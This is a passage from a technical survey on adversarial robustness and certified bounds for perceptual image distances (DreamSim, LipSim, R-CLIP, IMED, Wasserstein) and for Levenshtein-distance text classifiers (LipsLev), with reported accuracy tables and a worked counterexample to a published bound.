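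An attacker can also alter an image so that its learned distance to a different-looking image is small. Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that gives each new image the label of the most similar of 1,500 labelled ones. With DreamSim as the distance, the filter detected 95.6% of pornographic images. After an attacker changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, it detected 5.4% and labelled 84.0% as safe. A certificate in DreamSim distance could therefore guarantee the same label for a safe image and an altered pornographic one.

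Robustness can also disappear when a different learned distance limits the attack. In the R-LPIPS paper, Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained the weights of LPIPS on altered images, which made the distance harder to manipulate. They then attacked PAT's CIFAR-10 classifiers again, with a limit of 0.5 in R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. The accuracy of the version with AlexNet features fell from 9.8% to 0.2% under one attack and from 26.6% to 4.3% under another. However, R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for some altered images, so the same limit may allow larger changes. The researchers describe the changes as invisible but report no test with viewers.

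### LipSim: a 1-Lipschitz copy of DreamSim

LipSim addresses the circularity by putting a Lipschitz constraint on the network that measures the distance. DreamSim's own networks have no useful Lipschitz bound, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new network with such a bound to imitate them.

1. **A 1-Lipschitz student.** The student network has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, all of them 1-Lipschitz residual layers. The student learned to reproduce DreamSim's features on ImageNet photographs, without using their labels. It also had to give the same features for copies with altered colours, because the first versions relied too much on colour.
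2. **Projection.** The network adds a constant vector to the features to make them longer than 1, then shortens them to length exactly 1.
3. **Cosine distance.** The distance between two images is 1 minus the inner product of their features.
4. **Human choices.** Further training on NIGHTS rewards the network for putting the picture that people chose closer to the reference by a clear margin.

The constant vector is necessary because rescaling short vectors can increase the distance between them. For example, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, but 1.41 apart after both are rescaled to length 1. Rescaling never increases the distance between vectors whose lengths are at least 1. If an image's features are still too short, LipSim returns no answer, but this never happened on NIGHTS.

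Let f be the whole map from an image to its features. If an attacker adds δ to image x, its LipSim distance to another image z changes by

|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(z)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ · ‖f(z)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖,

because f is 1-Lipschitz and f(z) has length 1. The distance from an image to its own altered copy obeys a stricter limit. It is half the squared distance between their features, so it is at most ‖δ‖²/2. At a pixel distance of 1, this guarantees a value of at most 0.5, and in an experiment with attacks of that size the values were close to zero. For DreamSim they were typically around 0.6, as large as its distance between photographs of different things.

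### The certificate for a choice

In the forced-choice test, LipSim picks whichever of two pictures, a and b, is closer to a reference x. If it picks a, the margin M is the distance to b minus the distance to a, which equals f(x) · (f(a) − f(b)). Changing the reference by δ changes this product by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(a) − f(b)‖. The choice therefore can't change while

‖δ‖ < M / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖.

With a margin of 0.1 and features 0.5 apart, the certified radius is 0.2. The general formula M / (L√2) gives only 0.05, because the pair of distances has a Lipschitz constant of √2 and the formula ignores how similar a and b are. If the attacker perturbs a or b instead of the reference, only one of the two distances changes, and the choice is guaranteed to stay the same up to a radius of M, which is 0.1 here.

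LipSim matches human judgments less often than DreamSim on unaltered pictures, but it is much more robust to attacks. The table shows agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS when an attack changes the reference picture by a given pixel distance.

| Distance | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

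The certified scores are much lower. They count the choices that agree with people and have a certificate at the stated radius. Each row is for a network trained to reach a different margin.

| Margin in training | Unaltered | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

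Choosing between the two pictures by a coin tossed in advance would be right half the time. Changing the reference could not affect the choice, so the certified score would be 50% at every radius. LipSim's certified score is higher than this only at 36/255. With a training margin of 0.2, its certified score at 108/255 (a distance of 0.42) is 11.2%, although an attack at 0.5 left 82.9% of the choices right. Either the bound is loose or the attack is weak, or both. There is some evidence that the attack is weak. At a distance of 3, Croce and colleagues reduced the score of a LipSim network with the same training margin to 46.6%, while the original paper reports 61.8%.

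The radii are again pixel distances, and are as small as those in the tests of LipNeXt. A rotated or brightened copy of the reference gets no certificate, even if its LipSim distance from the original is small. LipSim guarantees that a better measure of similarity is stable under small pixel changes, but pixel distance still defines what an attacker may do.

That would still be useful to a classifier. LipSim's features are 1-Lipschitz in pixel distance, so if the classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L as a function of those features, their constant in pixel distance is at most L. A certificate in feature space would then also be valid in pixel distance with the same radius, a property the LPIPS prototypes lacked. The LipSim paper tests forced choices and image search, but not this kind of classifier.

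The Lipschitz constraint itself hardly limits which similarities LipSim can represent. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the constraint has no effect on images more than 2 apart in pixel distance, as different photographs nearly always are. The drop from 96.2% to 85.6% on unaltered pictures therefore probably comes from the difficulty of building and training 1-Lipschitz networks.

### Robust features without a guarantee

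More recent work has made perceptual distances harder to mislead by adversarial training, without certificates. Croce and colleagues adjusted a copy of CLIP so that an altered photograph's features stay close to those that the original CLIP gives the unaltered photograph. The alterations were at most 4/255 per pixel value. They called the result R-CLIP and compared it with other distances on NIGHTS:

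| Distance | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Euclidean attack, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| R-CLIP, adjusted to NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| LipSim (margin 0.5) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |

Adversarial training raised agreement with people on unaltered images, although it usually lowers accuracy on them. This held for every version of CLIP and DINO in the paper, on both NIGHTS and Zhang and colleagues' patches. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that tiny changes can alter, and that the remaining features have more to do with meaning. Robustness was much lower on the patches than on NIGHTS. R-CLIP agreed with people on 74.0% of the unaltered patches but only 6.0% under the Euclidean attack.

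With R-CLIP, the filter recognised 92.2% of pornographic images when they were unaltered and 75.0% under attack, compared with 65.8% and 26.2% with LipSim. Adjusting R-CLIP to the human choices in NIGHTS lowered its result on unaltered images to 85.0%, so closer agreement with people on one data set can make a distance less suitable for a particular classification task.

These results depend on the attacks tried, and a stronger attack could lower them. Croce and colleagues checked that more attack steps made little difference and that an attack without access to the network's gradients did no better. A certificate would make such checks unnecessary, but on NIGHTS the network without one is more accurate and harder to fool.

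### Uncertainty from distances between pretrained features

A learned distance can also be used to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which is the other purpose of distance-preserving features. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) propose GAPA, which measures distance from the training data inside a trained network without retraining it.

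GAPA runs the training data through the network once and stores the inputs to a chosen layer's activation function. To save space, it replaces groups of nearby points with their averages. For a new input, it finds the 50 closest stored points in Euclidean distance and uses them to calculate a Gaussian-process variance. As in SNGP, the variance is small near the stored points and grows with distance from them. Adding data to a Gaussian process with fixed settings never increases the variance, so using only 50 points gives a variance at least as large as using all the stored points would.

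GAPA leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A Gaussian process starts from a guess and corrects it where it differs from the data. GAPA uses the original activation function as its guess. This function already matches the stored data exactly, so there is nothing to correct. For example, a ReLU unit that would have returned 5 still returns 5, but now with a variance.

In later layers, a linear unit multiplies each incoming variance by the square of the corresponding weight and adds the results. With weights of 3 and −1 and variances of 0.2 and 0.1, the output variance is 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.9. This calculation assumes that the incoming units are independent, which is only approximately true.

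Bergna and colleagues report that GAPA matches or beats other methods for already trained networks in calibration and OOD detection. But it has no lower Lipschitz bound, so it can't detect an unfamiliar input whose features have collapsed onto those of the training data. Using an earlier layer may partly avoid this problem, though the distance there is probably closer to pixel distance.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compares several methods on three clusters of points in a plane. Variance grew with distance from the data both for SNGP and for a method that models uncertainty only in the last layer of an already trained network. The last-layer method did this without spectral normalisation or any other change to training. Like Liu and colleagues' result on two crescents, this result for points in a plane may not hold for photographs.

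## Distances built from data structure: linear filters, pixel transport and text edits

A learned distance such as LPIPS depends on a network that tiny pixel changes can mislead. The alternative is to define a distance by hand from known properties of the data. For example, neighbouring pixels are related, and typing errors usually change one character at a time. A hand-defined distance gives an attacker no feature network to exploit, and its mistakes are easier to find because it has a formula.

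### A linear change of distance

The simplest such distance applies an invertible matrix A to both images and measures the Euclidean distance between the results:

d_A(x, x′) = ‖A(x − x′)‖.

This is a true metric, because an invertible matrix never maps two different images to the same point. It also needs no new Lipschitz theory. Write u = Ax for the transformed image and g(u) = f(A⁻¹u) for the same classifier acting on transformed images. Then f(x) = g(u), and d_A(x, x′) = ‖u − u′‖, so these two conditions are the same inequality:

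‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · d_A(x, x′) and ‖g(u) − g(u′)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − u′‖.

The function f is L-Lipschitz in the new distance exactly when f∘A⁻¹ is L-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. For a single differentiable score f, the chain rule shows that this is equivalent to A⁻ᵀ∇f(x) having length at most L at every image x, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. If A shrinks a direction, the new distance assigns a smaller size to changes in that direction, so f has to be flatter in that direction.

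A bound for the whole network is therefore as easy to compute as before. One can apply A as a fixed first step, follow it with any 1-Lipschitz network, and use the ordinary certificate with d_A as the distance.

### Image Euclidean Distance

Wang, Zhang and Feng (2005), in *On the Euclidean distance*, proposed a distance of this form, called Image Euclidean Distance (IMED). It also multiplies changes in different pixels together, with a weight that falls with the distance rᵢⱼ between their positions:

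d² = (1/2π) · Σᵢⱼ exp(−rᵢⱼ²/2) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

This equals the pixel distance between slightly blurred copies of the images. For two neighbouring pixels, ignoring the constant 1/2π, each pixel has weight 1 with itself and exp(−½) ≈ 0.61 with its neighbour, so a change of (a, b) has squared length a² + b² + 1.21ab.

| Change to two neighbouring pixels | Pixel distance | IMED |
|---|---|---|
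| Move a white dot to the next pixel: (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.89 |
| Erase the dot: (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Brighten both pixels: (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.79 |

Moving the dot now costs less than erasing it, and the same is true of a line one pixel wide.

The matrix A for this example has rows (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The earlier classifier that decides which of two pixels is brighter has a certified radius of 0.42 in pixel distance at the image (0.8, 0.2). Its score can be written as x₁ − x₂, and multiplying the gradient (1, −1) by A⁻ᵀ raises its length from 1.41 to 2.26, so the radius in the new distance is 0.27. For a classifier that tests whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the same change of distance raises the radius at (0.8, 0.6) from 0.28 to 0.36.

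The blur has drawbacks on a full image. With its constant included, IMED preserves the length of a uniform change in brightness but shrinks a one-pixel checkerboard pattern by a factor of about 70. On a 32 × 32 greyscale image, a full-contrast black and white checkerboard is therefore only 0.23 from flat grey, ignoring the edges, whereas brightening every pixel by 0.01 moves an image by 0.32.

No choice of A solves the problem with the shifted stripes either. The flat grey square is the midpoint between the stripes and their shifted copy, so under any distance of the form ‖A(x − x′)‖ it is half as far from the stripes as the copy is.

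Wang and colleagues argue that IMED is the only intuitively reasonable Euclidean distance for images. Li and Lu (2009) say it is appealing because many standard recognition methods assume Euclidean distance and are hard to combine with other distances. The work was on image recognition and predates certified neural networks, so it reports no certified accuracy.

### Sobolev norms

A matrix can also weight each spatial frequency differently. A Sobolev norm multiplies the part of an image at frequency ω by (1 + ω²)^(s/2) before measuring the image's length. A positive s makes edges and fine texture count for more relative to large shapes, and a negative s does the reverse. If ω is in radians per pixel, one-pixel stripes have ω = π, so s = 1 multiplies their length by 3.3 and s = −1 divides it by 3.3. A uniform change in brightness has ω = 0, so its length stays the same.

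*Banach Wasserstein GAN* (Adler and Lunz, 2018) uses these norms to train an image generator. Like DUQ, it uses a gradient penalty, in this case to keep a discriminator roughly 1-Lipschitz. Earlier versions of the method measured the gradient in Euclidean length. If images are measured in a Sobolev norm with exponent s, the gradient condition above requires measuring the gradient in the norm with exponent −s. Adler and Lunz report better results with a suitable norm on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. These results show that the choice of distance affects training, but they aren't evidence that it makes a classifier more robust, and a gradient penalty doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant.

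### The cost of moving brightness

Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, treats an image's brightness as something that can move between pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, first rescale each image so that its pixel values add up to 1. Each move then counts as the amount of brightness moved times the distance it travels, and the distance between two images is the smallest total that turns one into the other. A distance of 0.1 could mean moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel.

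Shifting a whole image by one pixel gives a transport distance of 1, however much detail the image contains. The distance grows with how far the brightness moves. If a digit has 100 white pixels, ten of them in one stroke, moving that stroke one pixel sideways onto black gives a distance of 0.1. Erasing the stroke and rescaling the image spreads its tenth of the brightness over the other 90 pixels. If they are 8 pixels away on average, the distance is 0.8. Pixel distance instead ranks erasing the stroke as the smaller change.

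The striped image is still closer to flat grey, at distance 0.5, than to its shifted copy, at distance 1. Moving half of each white stripe's brightness into the neighbouring black stripe produces grey. This version of Wasserstein distance depends only on the difference between two images and grows in proportion to it, so flat grey, which is halfway between the stripes and their shifted copy, is again half as far away.

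Wong and colleagues built an attack for the Wasserstein distance that lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack to 76%, with 80.7% on unaltered images. A network certified in earlier work against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 kept 61% accuracy under the same attack without Wasserstein training, though its accuracy on unaltered images was only 66%.

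Those results were too optimistic because the attack was weak. It only approximated the closest allowed image after each step. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the images it found were well within the allowed distance from the original. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) changed the size and direction of the steps and attacked the same adversarially trained networks again. On MNIST at a radius of about 0.26, accuracy fell from 91% under the old attack to 8% under the new one. On CIFAR-10 at the largest radius they tested, it fell from 77% to 0%.

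### Brightness and everyday changes

Rescaling every image to the same total pixel value makes the Wasserstein distance between an image and a dimmed copy zero, so the rescaled distance is only a pseudometric. Hu, Salman and colleagues divided all the pixel values of MNIST digits by 30, and the adversarially trained network misclassified 86% of them. People would struggle to read these digits too, because the white strokes have a brightness of about 8 out of 255.

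The researchers close this loophole by allowing only changes that keep the total brightness the same, but this puts a slightly brighter copy of a photograph outside the ball at every radius. Under this distance, brightness also moves only within each colour channel, so changing a red object to blue is not a small movement either, even if its total brightness stays the same.

Everyday changes are also large by this measure. On MNIST, shifting a digit by 5% of the image width moved it 1.0 on average, and rotating it by 20° moved it 1.5. Hu, Salman and colleagues trained their own MNIST network against the stronger attack, and it kept 81% accuracy at a radius of 0.13 but only 41% at 0.51. It was no better than an ordinary network on real shifts and rotations. It correctly labelled 79.1% of digits rotated by 20°, compared with 91.9% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the training helped with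 blur, raising accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5% at the mildest level, and helped somewhat with the largest rotation.

The ball seems to contain too many kinds of change. A shift moves all the brightness in the same direction, but an attacker can move each pixel's brightness in a different direction. Requiring smooth movement would exclude most of these attacks. However, a direct limit on how much the movements vary is not convex, which makes the worst change harder to find.

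### Certificates for moving brightness

Wong and colleagues could not certify their networks with the methods they considered, which calculate a range of possible values for each pixel and pass the ranges through the network. In a digit with 100 white pixels, moving all the brightness of one pixel to a neighbour is a transport distance of 0.01. Within that radius, any single white pixel could turn black, so every white pixel's range extends down to zero. Together, the ranges allow a blank image, even though only one pixel can turn black at a time.

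A Lipschitz bound can be computed without these ranges. Any movement of brightness is a sum of steps between neighbouring pixels. A linear first layer multiplies each pixel by its own column of weights, so moving an amount t from one pixel to the next changes the layer's output by t times the difference between their columns. If distance counts steps along rows and columns, the layer's Lipschitz constant is the length of the largest such difference. Multiplying it by the spectral norms of the later layers gives a bound for the whole network. Straight-line distances are shorter by a factor of up to √2, so the bound for them is √2 times as large.

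Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, published the first certified defence for this distance, but based it on randomised smoothing. Their starting point is that the distance, counted along rows and columns, equals the smallest total flow between neighbouring pixels that turns one image into the other. For a single row of pixels, the flow across each gap is the difference between the two images' running totals:

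| | Pixel values | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| First row | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ½, 1, 1, 1 |
| Shifted row | 0, ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, 1, 1 |

The running totals differ by ½ at two positions, so the distance is 1. On a row, Wasserstein distance is therefore another linear change of distance, with the ℓ1 norm instead of the Euclidean one. On a two-dimensional image, brightness can move between two pixels by several routes, and the distance is the smallest possible total movement.

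The method adds random noise to the flows and takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the image. If a share p of the votes goes to the winning class, and σ is the noise level, the certified radius in straight-line distance is

(σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

At σ = 0.01, a share of 99.5% gives a radius of 0.0132. In practice the program uses a lower bound on p that holds with 95% confidence.

| Data set | Accuracy | Radius at which certified accuracy is 50% |
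|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.98% | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.57% | 0.000223 |

Adding noise to each pixel separately gave a radius of at most 0.0062 on MNIST. Flow noise does less damage because it moves brightness between neighbouring pixels. In a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, only flows across the edge change the total brightness, so the variance of that total is 40σ² instead of 100σ².

The radii are still tiny. A one-pixel shift is about 76 times the MNIST radius and about 4,500 times the CIFAR-10 one. Levine and Feizi found that their classifier withstood attacks roughly a hundred times larger than the certified radius, but they used the weak 2019 attack, so the true gap is probably smaller. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies the same smoothing to time series and reports limited success in certified accuracy and in accuracy under attack.

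### An edit distance for every layer

For text, the natural distance is Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. Luo and colleagues regard it as a principled basis for Lipschitz bounds on language models. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method for computing such bounds for convolutional text classifiers.

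Only the input consists of characters. Inner layers produce sequences of vectors, so they need a distance that also works between vectors. LipsLev uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which inserts zeros into two sequences to line them up as closely as possible, then adds up the lengths of the remaining differences. For example, the sequences 2, 9 and 2, 1, 9 are at distance 1, because a zero inserted between 2 and 9 lines up with the 1. Sequences that differ only by added zeros are at distance 0, so ERP is not quite a metric.

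The method then assigns a constant to each step:

- The first layer turns each character into a vector. One edit changes the sequence by at most the longest vector, for an insertion or deletion, or the largest distance between two vectors, for a replacement. The constant is the larger of these.
- A convolution applies one matrix to each position in a moving window and adds the results. Its constant is the sum of the matrices' norms.
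- ReLU has constant 1, and so does adding up the results over all windows.
- The gap between two classes' scores has a constant equal to the length of the difference between their weights.

If these constants are 2, 1, 1 and 1.5, their product is 3. A margin of 7 then certifies two edits, since 7/3 is about 2.33 and the distance is a whole number. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant so that the classifier is 1-Lipschitz.

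However, the constant for convolutions is wrong for insertions and deletions. A replacement changes one position in each window, but an insertion also pushes apart the characters on either side. For example, a convolution that adds neighbouring numbers has constant 2. It turns 1, 1 into 1, 2, 1, and turns 1, 0, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 1. The ERP distance is 0 between the inputs but 2 between the outputs. The published proof assumes that the same alignment of the two sequences is best for every position in the window, which isn't true here.

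The final bound can fail too. One counterexample is a filter ten characters wide for the pattern "ababababab", which adds ½ for each matching character and subtracts ½ for any other. With the vectors (½, −½) for a, (−½, ½) for b and (−½, −½) for x, and lengths in the ℓ∞ norm, the theorem implies that one edit changes the total by at most 10. In a long text of alternating a's and b's, nine windows cross the gap after a given a. Five of them match perfectly and score 5 each, for a total of 25. Inserting an x in the gap leaves windows with positive scores of 4, 4, 2 and 2, for a total of 12, so this one edit changes the total by 13.

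### Certified accuracy on text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested on news topics (AG-News), short film reviews (SST-2), longer film reviews (IMDB) and fake news. They also tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 for one text, which gives the exact accuracy at one edit. The table uses the version of LipsLev with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Data set | Accuracy | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
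|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The certified figures never exceed the exact ones or the accuracy under attack, so the error in the theorem probably produced few false certificates for these networks. But the certificates aren't proofs until someone corrects the constant. The fake-news results come from only 50 articles, though certified accuracy at two edits was almost the same on 1,000. At ten edits it was 4.3%.

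The constraint lowers accuracy a lot. On SST-2, the same design without it reached between 86% and 89% but certified nothing. Extra convolutional layers lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy, perhaps because they shrink the training gradients. LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It needed less than 0.02 seconds per text, while trying every single edit took between 2 seconds and 20 minutes.

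Randomised smoothing, which here deleted 90% of the characters at random, did better than LipsLev on SST-2 but much worse on AG-News, where it certified less than 5% at one edit. The comparison favours LipsLev because the smoothing used networks trained for LipsLev rather than on texts with deletions.

Most current language models are transformers, and LipsLev doesn't apply to them. One obstacle is that transformers usually group characters into tokens first, and one edit can change the grouping. Their unbounded attention layers are another obstacle.

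### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Typing errors usually change a text by a small Levenshtein distance, but so do some edits that change its meaning. Replacing one letter turns "I would now recommend it" into "I would not recommend it". If a classifier correctly labels the first sentence positive and is certified robust to one edit there, it must also label the second one positive, which is wrong. Inserting "not" and a space can make a positive review negative with four edits, while replacing "good" with "excellent" takes nine and keeps the review positive.

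How much this matters depends on the task. Adding "not" to a news report rarely changes its topic, so a radius of four edits could be reasonable for AG-News but too large for film reviews. AG-News texts with a certificate for one edit were also longer, averaging 259 characters compared with 228 for those without. The exact test showed the same tendency, so the loose bound isn't the only cause. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character usually alters the meaning of a long text less than that of a short one.
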